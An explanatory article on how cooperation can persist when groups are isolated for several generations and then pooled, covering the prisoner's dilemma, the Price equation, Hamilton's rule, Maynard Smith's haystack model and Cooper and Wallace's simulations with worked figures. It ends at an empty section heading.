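# Cooperation among agents in groups that are isolated, interact repeatedly and are periodically pooled

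## How isolation, repetition and pooling fit together

In evolutionary biology and game theory, cooperation means giving something up so that others benefit. Its survival is hard to explain because agents that take the benefits without giving anything up do better than the cooperators around them. A process that multiplies successful agents should therefore eventually leave only the takers. One proposed solution is a cycle in which agents form small groups, interact and reproduce only within them for a while, then mix into a single population from which new groups form. John Maynard Smith modeled this cycle in 1964 with hypothetical mice living in haystacks, and researchers have since run versions of it with bacteria, robots and language models.

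Tide pools on a rocky shore go through a similar cycle of isolation and pooling. Geyrhofer and Brenner (2020), in *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, describe how high tide mixes the microbes of all the pools and brings in fresh nutrients, while at low tide each pool holds a few founders that multiply separately from the rest. Experimenters can imitate this in the laboratory by merging and reseeding tiny droplets. The time spent apart is the isolation time, g, counted in generations, and the mixing is pooling. Selection acts both within groups, where defectors (the takers) out-reproduce cooperators, and at pooling, where groups with many cooperators supply more of the next population because they have grown larger. Whether cooperators last depends on which effect is bigger.

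### The two games

Most models of the cycle use one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents meet. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the agent named on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

Defecting pays c more whatever the partner does, and yet two cooperators earn b − c each while two defectors earn nothing.

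The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group of n. Each member may put c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of k, and all n members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back k/n of each unit it puts in. With k = 5 and n = 10, contributing one unit creates five units for the group and returns half a unit to the contributor. When k is between 1 and n, each member earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most when everyone contributes.

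The problem remains when k exceeds n, even though a contribution then earns its giver a profit. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) show why in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*. They split each payoff into the part that comes from an agent's own act and the part that comes from its companions. A cooperator cannot be its own companion, so it always has one fewer cooperator among its companions than a defector in the same group has. With this difference included, the cooperator trails by exactly c, however large k is. Biologists call the profitable case weak altruism and the unprofitable one strong altruism. The prisoner's dilemma above is always the strong kind, since the giver gets nothing back.

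### Two meanings of "repeated"

Writers on this subject use "repeated interaction" for two different processes, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them.

One meaning of repetition is several generations of reproduction inside a group. Offspring inherit their parents' strategy, whether cooperation or defection, and agents have no memory of past interactions, so only the make-up of the group changes. Cooper and Wallace (2001) use this sense in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, where agents interact for g generations before a "dispersion phase" mixes them. They also call a single generation a "round" of interaction, which could be mistaken for a round of a game.

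The other kind of repetition is repeated play, in which the same agents meet again and can respond to what happened last time. Their behaviour can change while the make-up of the group stays the same. Suppose a group of ten contains two cooperators who contribute in the first round and continue only if at least half the group did. They contribute once, see that the other eight did not, and stop. Two unconditional cooperators in the same group would keep contributing for as long as the group lasted. With b = 5 and c = 1, and each benefit split among the other nine members, each of them would lose 0.44 a round, or almost 9 over twenty rounds. Conditional cooperation of this kind is reciprocity, and it needs memory, which the first kind of repetition does not.

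Pooling ends a run of generations inside a group but leaves the offspring in the population. It also separates partners who had learned about each other, so reciprocity has to start over unless agents carry their records with them. A model can include both reciprocity and groups that last for several generations. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) models altruists that respond to earlier outcomes, in groups that exchange migrants from generation to generation. It finds that this conditional altruism can spread from rarity at realistic group sizes and levels of migration, but the result provides little evidence about altruists who give unconditionally.

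### One cycle in numbers

The simplest case has one generation of isolation and no memory. Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. As in Cooper and Wallace's model, every agent receives a base payoff f = 1 from outside the game, each cooperator gives up c = 1 and provides b = 5, split evenly among its nine groupmates, and an agent's payoff is the number of offspring it leaves before it dies. The fractions in the table are expected numbers.

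| | Cooperators before | Share before | Size after | Cooperators after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 42 | 31.1 | 0.741 |
| Second group | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 18 | 1.1 | 0.062 |
| Pooled | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 60 | 32.2 | 0.537 |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall. In the first group, a cooperator leaves 3.89 offspring and a defector leaves 5.44. In the second, a cooperator leaves 0.56 and a defector leaves 2.11. The overall share of cooperators rises because most cooperators live in the first group and most defectors live in the second, and a cooperator in the first group leaves more offspring than a defector in the second.

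Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend that holds in every part of a data set reverses in the whole, as it does here. Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, propose looking for this pattern in bacterial films as a sign that group structure is helping cooperators. Biologists can measure it without breaking up the film for comparison. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, objects that a well-known group selection model by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson is not a true case of the paradox, but the arithmetic above holds whether or not the pattern is called Simpson's paradox.

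The cooperators' share rises only if the two groups start with very different numbers of cooperators. If half of each group cooperates at the start, the total after one generation is again 60, because the population starts with the same number of cooperators, but their share falls from 0.50 to 0.370. With seven cooperators in one group and three in the other, the share still falls, to 0.444.

They also have to be reflected in group size at the moment of pooling. Suppose the habitat could feed only ten agents per group, so both groups shrank back to ten before mixing. The pooled share would then be the plain average of 0.741 and 0.062, which is 0.401, and the cooperators would have lost. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) makes the general point that where space or food sets every group's output, there is little selection among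 groups, and selection within them decides the outcome.

### The Price equation

George Price, working in the early 1970s, found a way to write the two effects as separate terms. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, w the factor by which that group grows, P the share of cooperators in the whole population and W the average growth factor. For groups that start at equal size,

ΔP = Cov(w, p)/W + E(w Δp)/W.

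The change in the overall share of cooperators is the sum of a between-group term and a within-group term. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the two terms this way. The covariance in the between-group term is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The within-group term averages the change inside each group, giving more weight to groups that grow more.

In the example, the groups grow by factors of 4.2 and 1.8, an average of 3. The between-group term is +0.120 and the within-group term is −0.083, so the overall share of cooperators rises by 0.037, from 0.50 to 0.537. If both groups instead start with half cooperators, the between-group term is zero and the within-group term is −0.130.

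The equation also gives the variance between groups that cooperators need. In this game, a group's growth rises linearly with its share of cooperators, p, so the covariance equals b − c, here 4, times the variance of p between groups. Within a group, a defector's lead over a cooperator is c + b/(n − 1), about 1.56, and the within-group term is this lead times the variance within groups. If cooperators start as half of the population, the two terms cancel when the between-group variance is 0.07. That variance is 0.09 when groups of ten have either eight or two cooperators, 0.04 when they have either seven or three, and only about 0.025 when they are drawn at random from a large population.

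Researchers dispute how much the Price equation explains. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports the complaint of Martin Nowak, Roger Highfield and Matthijs van Veelen that it is a tautology, like the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but argues that an identity can still show where a change comes from, much as an analysis of variance does. He grants, however, that the equation alone cannot follow a population through many rounds of selection. This is a serious limit for the cycle, because the pooled share of 0.537 does not determine what happens next. That depends on how the next groups form, which the equation does not describe.

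The split is also not unique. The version above uses the cooperators' share at the start of the growth phase in the covariance, while Geyrhofer and Brenner use the share at the end. Their terms for the same example would be +0.136 and −0.099, with the same total, so it is unwise to treat +0.120 as *the* strength of group selection.

Some biologists would drop the phrase altogether. Across both groups in the example, cooperators leave an average of 3.22 offspring and defectors 2.78. One can therefore say that individual cooperators did better because they were more often grouped with other cooperators, without mentioning the fitness of groups. Powers and colleagues regard the two descriptions as compatible, and add that an outcome with no explanation in terms of individuals would be "mystical". That seems right for this model, where a group's growth is the average number of offspring its members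 leave.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

The individual description requires a measure of assortment, r, the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than they would by chance. Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017), in *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, define it as the regression of an agent's own type on the types of its co-players. With two types, r is the share of cooperators among the average cooperator's groupmates minus their share among the average defector's groupmates. For two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two, these shares are 0.644 and 0.356, so r is 0.289.

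Cooperators then increase when

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s with r as the genetic relatedness between giver and receiver. In the example rb is 1.44 and c is 1, so cooperators gain. In the half-and-half groups r is −0.11, because each cooperator has four cooperators among its nine companions and each defector has five. Joshi and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of moving agents that formed and left groups freely, could not tell cooperators from defectors, and scattered their offspring at random. The cooperators' share rose when rb exceeded c, as the rule predicts.

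Values of r are not always directly comparable between papers. In a public goods game, a cooperator also receives a share of its own contribution, and Fletcher and Doebeli include that share in r. Their formula gives 0.36 for the same two groups. Frank (2011) also gets 0.36, by dividing the variance between groups (0.09) by the total variance (0.25).

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, notes general agreement that the simple rule works when the effects of social behaviour on fitness are linear and independent, so that each additional cooperator adds the same amount regardless of who else is present. The worked example meets this condition. Conditional cooperators with a threshold generally do not, since a single contributor can determine whether the whole group cooperates or gives up. Van Veelen derives rules with additional terms for such cases.

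Fletcher and Doebeli argue that the essential condition for cooperation is that agents with the cooperative trait receive more help than agents without it, whoever the helpers are. Relatedness is one source of this assortment, but it is not essential. On this view, reciprocity can produce assortment, as group structure can. A conditional cooperator that stops helping defectors directs its help towards other cooperators, which raises r without anyone moving to a different group.

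In a large population, random grouping alone gives r = 0, because cooperators and defectors have, on average, the same mix of other group members. For memoryless agents in the prisoner's dilemma, one generation of isolation followed by random regrouping therefore always favours defectors. Cooper and Wallace identify two conditions that can change this result. Either cooperators must tend to end up together when groups form, or the groups must stay isolated for several generations, so that small chance differences between them have time to grow. But each added generation also lets defectors take over more of each mixed group. Frank points out that if group size is limited, the defectors' gains within groups come to dominate as the generations add up.

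## The haystack model and Wilson's reply

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers. He proposed that they gather in displays that reveal how crowded the population is, and breed less when it is dense, so the group does not exhaust its food. But an animal that holds back leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that does not. The argument therefore works only if groups of restrained breeders do better than groups of unrestrained ones, as Wynne-Edwards recognised. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, John Maynard Smith recalled that his colleagues had "swallowed it whole", apart from the population geneticists and a few others such as David Lack at Oxford.

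In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, a three-page letter to *Nature*, Maynard Smith (1964) considered how far the claim was likely to be true. He accepted that restraint in breeding reduces an animal's own reproductive success, and modeled whether differences between groups could preserve such restraint. Two years later, the biologist George C. Williams pursued a different criticism, that breeding less in crowded conditions can serve an animal's own long-run interest, so the facts can be explained without group selection.

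### A year in the haystacks

He began with three conditions, which a blog post on the history of ecology, *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012), quotes in full. Groups must breed apart for a time, because selection removes restraint from mixed groups. Each group must start from one or a few founders, since otherwise no group would consist entirely of restrained animals. A group that outgrows its food must not immediately spread onto its neighbours' supply.

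Maynard Smith's imaginary mice meet all three conditions. A single fertilised female colonises each haystack, bringing four genes, two of her own and two from her mate. Each gene makes its carriers either timid (the cooperators) or aggressive (the defectors). Her descendants breed inside the haystack for several generations. If even one of the four genes is aggressive, the aggressive gene completely replaces the timid one by harvest. If all four are timid, the mice stay timid and the haystack produces more of them than an aggressive haystack does. At harvest the mice scatter and mate across the whole meadow, and the mated females colonise the next year's haystacks.

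The economist Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, reduces this to an equivalent model with two founders that reproduce without sex. The simplification works because every haystack contains only one kind of gene by harvest. Each mouse then carries two identical copies, and a mated pair behaves like two founders of one type each. Suppose a haystack with any aggressive founder yields M mice and an all-timid haystack yields (1 + K)M. The founder named on the left then leaves this many descendants:

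| | Co-founder timid | Co-founder aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | (1 + K)M/2 | 0 |
| Aggressive | M | M/2 |

Let x be the share of timid mice in the meadow. A timid founder leaves x(1 + K)M/2 descendants on average, and an aggressive founder leaves (1 + x)M/2. Timid mice therefore increase only if

xK > 1.

Since x cannot exceed 1, K must be greater than 1, so timid haystacks must produce more than twice as many mice as the others. Even then, timid mice spread only if they are already common. If timid haystacks produce three times as many mice (K = 2), the threshold is one half. A timid share of 0.60 rises to 0.63 after one cycle, but a share of 0.40 falls to 0.36. For timid mice to spread from a share of 1 per cent, timid haystacks would have to produce more than a hundred times as many mice as the others.

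Mating before the mice scatter makes the condition easier to meet, because it keeps timid genes together. If a fraction m of females mate in their home haystack, a rare timid gene spreads when m(1 + K) exceeds 1. With a 10 per cent advantage in output (K = 0.1), that requires 91 per cent of females to mate at home.

Cooperators can persist here even though the founders meet at random, which seems to contradict the rule that random regrouping favours defectors. Bergstrom attributes this to the several generations of isolation, which change the game between founders. When K is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and aggressive mice always win. When K is above 1, it is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's move, so an all-timid population and an all-aggressive one are both stable.

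### The fate of mixed haystacks

The pessimistic result comes mostly from the zero in the table. A rare timid founder nearly always shares its haystack with an aggressive one, and its line then dies out. All-timid haystacks have a high output, but they are too rare for it to matter much.

Suppose instead that a mixed haystack with K = 2 has an intermediate output of 2M, and that timid mice fall from half of its founders to 30 per cent of its inhabitants at harvest. The timid founder then leaves 0.6M descendants, while the typical aggressive founder, paired with another aggressive mouse, leaves 0.5M. Timid mice therefore spread from rarity, even though their share falls within mixed haystacks. If they had fallen to 20 per cent, the timid founder would have left 0.4M and they would have declined. The result depends on how much cooperators lose before mixing, and Maynard Smith assumed the largest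 possible loss.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson called this assumption "fatally biased" in an essay for a general audience, ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8*. In the sequel, *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*, he imagined a haystack that starts with one altruistic gene and three selfish ones. After ten generations, the altruistic gene's frequency might have fallen from 25 to 8 per cent, but the haystack might be 40 per cent more productive than an all-selfish one.

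With those figures, cooperators need not vanish, but a rare cooperator would not spread. Its share would be 8 per cent of an output of 1.4, or 0.112, whereas each founding gene in an all-selfish haystack supplies 0.25. Without Maynard Smith's assumption, the outcome depends on the costs, the benefits and the isolation time.

Writers disagree about whether Maynard Smith biased the model against group selection. The biologist Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that it had become the standard case even though a single cheater was enough to ruin a group. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* answers that Maynard Smith chose his three conditions to help group selection. Both views are partly right, since isolation and few founders make haystacks differ sharply, which helps cooperators, while the complete takeover of mixed haystacks by cheaters hurts them. Pollock also claimed that Wynne-Edwards never relied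 on separate groups. This is harder to accept, because Bergstrom quotes Wynne-Edwards describing species as gathered into "more or less isolated populations".

### Groups that last one stage of life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, Maynard Smith's letter and Williams's 1966 book abruptly ended an uncritical tradition of explaining behaviour by the good of the species. Later models mostly described small populations fixed in space, with few migrants and frequent extinctions, and biologists concluded that these conditions were rare in nature.

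In *A theory of group selection*, Wilson (1975) proposed a shorter-lived kind of group. Animals eat, compete and face predators in much smaller groups than the population in which they later mix. A caterpillar, for example, lives on one or a few plants, but the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. Wilson called these smaller groups trait-groups. They need to last only one stage of life, so the cycle does not require generations of isolation or the extinction of groups.

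Suppose each cooperator changes its own fitness by d and that of every other member of its group by h. In a single group, cooperators gain on defectors only if d is greater than h. For many groups of size N, Wilson's condition for cooperators to increase can be written

d > h(1 − NV),

where V is the share of the total variation in type that lies between groups. If all groups have the same make-up, V is 0 and the condition is the same as for a single group. If every group contains only one type, V is 1, and cooperators spread whenever their acts benefit the group as a whole. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in one and two in the other, V is 0.36. A cooperator could then give up as much as 2.6 times what it gave each companion.

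Random grouping makes V equal 1/N on average, which reduces the condition to d > 0. Weak altruism can then spread, but strong altruism requires groups that differ more than they would by chance.

Wilson's example of such groups is insect larvae. Females arrive at feeding sites at random, each lays a clutch of eggs, and the larvae from different clutches mingle. With five eggs per clutch, the condition becomes d > −4h, so a larva could give up almost four times what it gave each companion. Wilson wrote that this fell outside the traditional idea of kin selection because the larvae mix freely. But the groups differ more than they would by chance only because each mother adds five siblings at once, so a supporter of kin selection could fairly claim the example.

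Pooling is essential in this model too, since defectors would take over any mixed trait-group that stayed apart.

### The haystack model revisited

Wilson revised Maynard Smith's haystack model in a 1987 paper in *Evolution*. He kept the assumptions that a single fertilised female founds each haystack and that the groups stay isolated for generations. But instead of having selfish mice automatically take over every mixed haystack, he gave altruism a cost c and a benefit b. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, compared his simulations with a calculation based on Hamilton's rule, rb > c.

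In the simulations, with clutches of five and all mating after dispersal, the altruistic gene became much more common once b/c passed about 1.8. When half the females mated at home, the threshold fell to about 1.4. Over a narrow range of b/c, both genes persisted. Wilson concluded that altruism could spread from rarity at reasonable costs and benefits, whereas under Maynard Smith's 1964 assumption a rare cooperator had almost no chance without mating at home.

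The calculation gives nearly the same thresholds. Full siblings have a relatedness r of 0.5, so after one generation cooperation requires b/c above 2. A second generation in a haystack with a clutch of five raises r to 0.55, because some of the four founding genes become more common than others by chance. Dividing 1 by 0.55 gives the threshold of 1.8. With half the females mating at home, r is 0.71 and the threshold is 1.4.

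Taylor and Wilson also calculated r for groups of constant size that stay apart for longer, with all mating after dispersal. The thresholds in the table are 1/r.

| Generations apart | r in groups of 20 | b/c must exceed | r in groups of 50 | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
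| 80 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

The calculation covers cooperation only in the last generation before mixing, and it assumes selection so weak that gene frequencies change almost entirely by chance, so it does not show that groups should be left apart as long as possible. If costs and benefits are larger, defectors displace cooperators over the generations. Growth also matters, since r stayed near 0.56 even after 30 to 50 generations when groups expanded exponentially from clutches of six. Wilson's simulations were also limited, because they left out chance changes in gene frequency after the second generation.

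### Group selection or kin selection?

Taylor and Wilson used Hamilton's rule, which has no term for the output of haystacks, to predict the thresholds of a simulation that Wilson regarded as group selection. Their agreement is good evidence that Hamilton's rule and group selection can describe the same process.

Maynard Smith recalled an evening in Oxford when he, Lack, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and the zoologist Arthur Cain agreed that Wynne-Edwards was wrong and Hamilton was right. They chose the term "kin selection" so that people would not confuse Hamilton's idea with group selection. Yet Maynard Smith's own model blurred the distinction. He found that selection between groups could work if the members of each group were alike and the groups differed from one another. He obtained such groups by starting each with one pregnant female, whose descendants were all close relatives.

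Hamilton moved towards a broader view. In 1975 he wrote that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because a gene for altruism also affects their choice of habitat (quoted in Skyrms 2002). Wilson treated kin selection as a subset of his own theory. In his thesis, he conceded that trait-groups cannot explain any trait that kin selection could not also explain, though they widen the range of situations in which such traits evolve.

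Changing the number of founders illustrates the equivalence of the two accounts. Suppose two unrelated females found each haystack instead of one, and the mice mix after one generation. On the kin selection account, only about half of a mouse's companions are now its siblings, so r falls from 0.5 to about 0.25 and b/c must exceed 4 instead of 2. On the group selection account, doubling the founders halves the variance between haystacks, which raises the required benefit by the same amount.

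The accounts also agree that the food limit removes selection between groups. Taylor and Wilson reach this result by showing that when a mouse receives help, its extra offspring displace those of its relatives, and the total benefit can only equal the cost.

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and Wilson accept the arithmetic but object to describing the cycle only by the average success of individuals. They use the term "averaging fallacy" for concluding from such an average that no group selection took place. They count animals as a group if they affect one another's fitness through the trait in question, so a family can be a group and kin selection can be a case of group selection.

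Critics find this definition too broad. Maynard Smith pointed out in 1976 that relatives can help one another in a population with no group boundaries, such as plants that affect only their nearest neighbours. Wilson did allow each plant to be the centre of its own trait-group in his 1975 paper, but such a group differs for every member, which makes it very unlike a haystack.

The blog post *How does altruism evolve?* draws on work by the biologists Kay, Keller and Lehmann to argue that, in models that attribute the spread of altruism to population structure, altruism spreads because the structure makes neighbours related. The post disputes Martin Nowak's view that structure can be enough for altruism to spread without relatedness.

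The philosophers Birch and Okasha (2015) look for a way to choose between the descriptions case by case. According to *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014), a summary of their paper, they suggest that "causal aptness" could show when kin selection is useful and when an alternative is better, but they grant that the idea needs more development. On this approach, it would be natural to describe separate haystacks with different harvests in terms of groups, and neighbouring plants in terms of kin.

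The choice matters less for predicting whether cooperation lasts than the dispute suggests. In a 2007 passage quoted in *Sociobiology 3*, Wilson and the entomologist E. O. Wilson accept that someone who only wants to know whether a trait evolves need not examine levels of selection. In *The genetical theory of social behaviour*, Lehmann and Rousset (2014) find that relatedness, costs and benefits predict the direction of change however common the trait is, provided that selection is weak, gene effects are additive, and the environment and demography stay constant. In Maynard Smith's model, selection is strong and the direction of change depends on how common timid mice already are.

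Either account can mislead if it is applied only at the harvest. By then every mouse in a haystack shares the same gene, so r is 1 and Hamilton's rule seems to favour any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost. Counting the mice also seems to favour cooperation, since with K = 2 each timid haystack has produced three times as many mice as each of the others. Yet if timid mice were 40 per cent of the founders, their share still falls to 36 per cent, because the timid lines in mixed haystacks died out before the harvest. A correct forecast has to follow costs and benefits from one set of founders to the next.

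## How long groups must stay isolated

Taylor and Wilson found that the longer haystacks stay apart, the smaller the benefit cooperation needs, but they assumed selection was too weak for defectors to spread much during that time. The economists Cooper and Wallace dropped that assumption in their 2001 working paper, which later appeared in *Oxford Economic Papers*. Their model applies the full costs and benefits in every generation, pools the groups after g generations, and compares the share of cooperators with the starting share. It also allows for mutation, so no group stays free of defectors forever.

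### Why one generation is too short

In a group of n agents with a share p of cooperators, a cooperator has np − 1 cooperators among its n − 1 companions, and a defector has np. Payoffs are numbers of offspring:

- a cooperator leaves f − c + b(np − 1)/(n − 1);
- a defector leaves f + b·np/(n − 1).

Here f is the payoff from outside the game. The group grows by a factor of f + p(b − c). The cooperators' next share is p times a cooperator's number of offspring, divided by that growth factor. Repeating these calculations g times gives the group's size and make-up at pooling.

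For a single generation, Cooper and Wallace's Proposition 1 gives the exact amount by which groups must differ. It is easiest to read with the V of Wilson's trait-group model, the share of the total variation in type that lies between groups. Cooperators increase if and only if

(nV − 1)/(n − 1) > c/b.

The left-hand side is the assortment r, so the proposition is Hamilton's rule in another form. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, where r is 0.289, cooperators gain if the benefit is more than about 3.5 times the cost.

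When groups form at random and last one generation, the left-hand side is −1/(N − 1) for a population of N agents, or −0.005 for 200 agents. No benefit is large enough to meet the condition, so cooperators die out. On average, the population changes just as it would if everyone belonged to one big group.

Cooper and Wallace also consider a more uneven way of forming groups, in which every number of cooperators from 0 to n is equally likely. The left-hand side is then one third for any group size, and cooperators gain if b exceeds 3c. But all mixtures can be equally likely only when half the population cooperates. Once the share rises above half, groups must form in some other way, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that cooperators would go on to take over the whole population. Cooper and Wallace leave open how groups could come to be sorted this way.

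Their result about random groups assumes that offspring copy a single parent and that nothing else about the agents matters. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) drops the first assumption and proves that strong altruism can evolve in random groups that last one generation if each offspring has two parents. When the cost is small and the shared benefit is large, cooperation is the only stable outcome.

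Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, relax the second assumption. They simulated 240 agents in random groups of four that lasted one generation. A gene for altruism reduced its carrier's fitness by 0.1 units and raised the combined fitness of the other three members by 0.2 units. They introduced the gene on its own more than 250,000 times, and it disappeared every time. They then placed it on a chromosome among other genes that made genetically diverse groups more productive. When reproduction rarely separated neighbouring genes, the altruistic gene could last for thousands of generations because it was inherited with successful combinations of the others.

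Altruism seldom took over, though. In the paper's most fully described set of runs, with 64 of these other genes, it took over about five times in 8,652 introductions. Each introduction made up about 5 per cent of the population, and a gene with no effect would take over from that starting share about once in 20 attempts. Hitchhiking can therefore occasionally let altruism take over, but it did not give altruism an advantage here.

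### A threshold for pairs

The smallest version of the model shows what a second generation changes. Suppose agents form random pairs, f and c are both 1, and there is no mutation.

Two cooperators leave b offspring each, all of them cooperators, so after g generations each founder has b^g descendants. In a mixed pair, the cooperator spends its whole payoff on its partner, receives nothing and leaves no offspring. The defector leaves b + 1 offspring, which have nobody to exploit and only replace themselves from then on. Two defectors also just replace themselves. The founder named on the left therefore has this many descendants at pooling:

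| | Co-founder cooperates | Co-founder defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b^g | 0 |
| Defector | b + 1 | 1 |

If a share P of the population cooperates, the average cooperator has P·b^g descendants. The average defector has P(b + 1) + (1 − P), or 1 + Pb. Cooperators gain when P·b^g is greater than 1 + Pb, which means

P > 1/(b^g − b).

With one generation of isolation, a cooperator's expected payoff is Pb and a defector's is 1 + Pb. Both expect the same benefit from a random companion, but the defector also keeps the 1 that the cooperator gives up. Raising b increases both payoffs equally, so it cannot give cooperators the higher payoff.

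In the second generation, the descendants of two cooperators help one another and multiply by b again, while the mixed pairs have no cooperators left. The next table shows the starting share that cooperators need, and the share they reach at pooling if b is 3 and they start at one half.

| Generations apart | Share needed, b = 2 | Share needed, b = 3 | Share needed, b = 10 | Share at pooling from 0.5, b = 3 |
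|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.011 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.942 |

Longer isolation lowers the threshold, but never to zero. A cooperator has descendants only if its partner also cooperates, which rarely happens when cooperators are rare. If one agent in a hundred cooperates, b is 3 and the pairs stay apart for two generations, the average cooperator has 0.09 descendants and the average defector has 1.03. Below the threshold, the cooperators' share keeps falling over repeated cycles, because each pooling leaves fewer cooperators to meet each other. With the same b and g, a share of 0.10 falls to 0.07 after one cycle, while a share of 0.20 rises to 0.22.

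Isolation turns the founders' game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as it does in Bergstrom's account of the haystacks. In this model, the change happens once b^g exceeds b + 1. With b = 3, this happens at the second generation, when the payoff for joint cooperation rises from 3 to 9 while the payoff for exploiting a cooperator stays at 4.

Bergstrom describes a 1976 model by Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel in which larger groups behave similarly. Groups start with any number of founders, members reproduce continuously, and each cooperator's contribution is shared among all members, including the giver. If groups last only a short time, cooperators win only when their own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. If groups last long enough, an all-cooperator population and an all-defector population are both stable whenever b is larger than c. A single defector in a group of cooperators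 does well at first, but as its descendants take over, the group's growth slows so much that the defector ends up with fewer descendants than a cooperator would have had in its place.

### Neither too short nor too long

Cooper and Wallace simulated larger groups with mutation. They tried every group size from 2 to 10 and every whole-number benefit from 2 to 10 times the cost, with f and c still equal to 1. Half of the agents cooperated at the start, and the groups formed at random. Mutation switched the type of 1 per cent of agents in each generation. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of group size and benefit, with 100 groups in the main set of simulations.

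Groups of four with b = 3 show what usually happens. The figures below come from applying the growth equations, without mutation, to random groups in their expected proportions.

| Generations apart | Cooperators' share if pooled then | Part of all cooperators that live in groups with four cooperative founders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 68% |
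| 4 | 0.52 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 98% |

At first the cooperators' share falls, because most of them live with defectors, who reproduce faster. Only one group in 16 starts with four cooperators, but these groups triple in size every generation. By the fifth generation they contain nearly all the cooperators and make up most of the population. Pooling after one, two or three generations happens while the cooperators' share is still low.

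Without mutation, there would be no need to pool the groups soon after that, because an all-cooperator group would keep tripling and eventually outnumber everyone else. In Cooper and Wallace's runs without mutation, cooperators took over whenever chance had produced at least one all-cooperator group. When there was no such group, defectors eventually took over every mixed group and cooperators vanished, though in some of these runs the cooperators' share first recovered to one half or more.

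Mutation puts defectors into the all-cooperator groups as well. With b = 3, a defector that appears among cooperators leaves about four offspring for every three of theirs, and its descendants inherit the advantage. The equations give the following course for a group that starts with four cooperators and has the 1 per cent mutation rate:

| Generations apart | Share of cooperators in the group |
|---|---|
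| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.04 |

After eight generations, a group like this is very large and still mostly cooperative, but after fifteen it is a large group of defectors. If the groups never mixed, every one would end this way, and cooperators would survive only as occasional mutants. Pooling the groups before this happens spreads the cooperators among new groups, some of which again start without any defectors.

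For groups of four with a benefit of b = 3, Cooper and Wallace found that cooperators recovered their starting share of one half if groups were pooled after 5 to 10 generations. Larger benefits widened this range and larger groups narrowed it. The range was 2 to 15 generations for groups of five with b = 10, but only 7 to 10 for groups of eight with b = 6. Isolation for about eight generations favoured cooperators most, because it allowed them to last in the largest groups.

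Cooperators that recover once may still die out later, so Cooper and Wallace also repeated the whole cycle for three combinations of settings. With groups of five, b = 10 and no mutation, pooling every eight generations led to a population of cooperators in nearly all runs. With groups of eight, b = 6 and no mutation, either cooperators or defectors took over. An all-cooperator group formed in the first round of about 31 per cent of these runs, and the outcome depended mainly on whether one did.

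With mutation, groups of four, b = 3 and pooling every eight generations, the share of agents that cooperated settled into a lasting cycle between about 65 and 81 per cent. The share fell after each pooling as defectors exploited cooperators in the new mixed groups. It then rose as the more cooperative groups outgrew the others, and began to fall again before the next pooling.

Cooper and Wallace find this result more convincing than the runs without mutation because it does not need groups to remain entirely cooperative. Groups that start out entirely cooperative still matter a great deal. In the example with four founders, the groups with four cooperative founders produce the recovery, and mutation erodes their cooperation only slowly. Cooperation would be much less likely to recover in a population whose groups were too large, or whose cooperators were too few, for such groups to form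 by chance.

The range of isolation times that favour cooperators also depends on how much groups can grow. In eight generations, four cooperators and their descendants become a group of about 18,000, even with mutation, while a group of four defectors stays at about four. Bacteria in fresh nutrients might show such a difference for a while, but mice in a haystack would run out of food, and the range would be different or might not exist.

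### Starting from rarity

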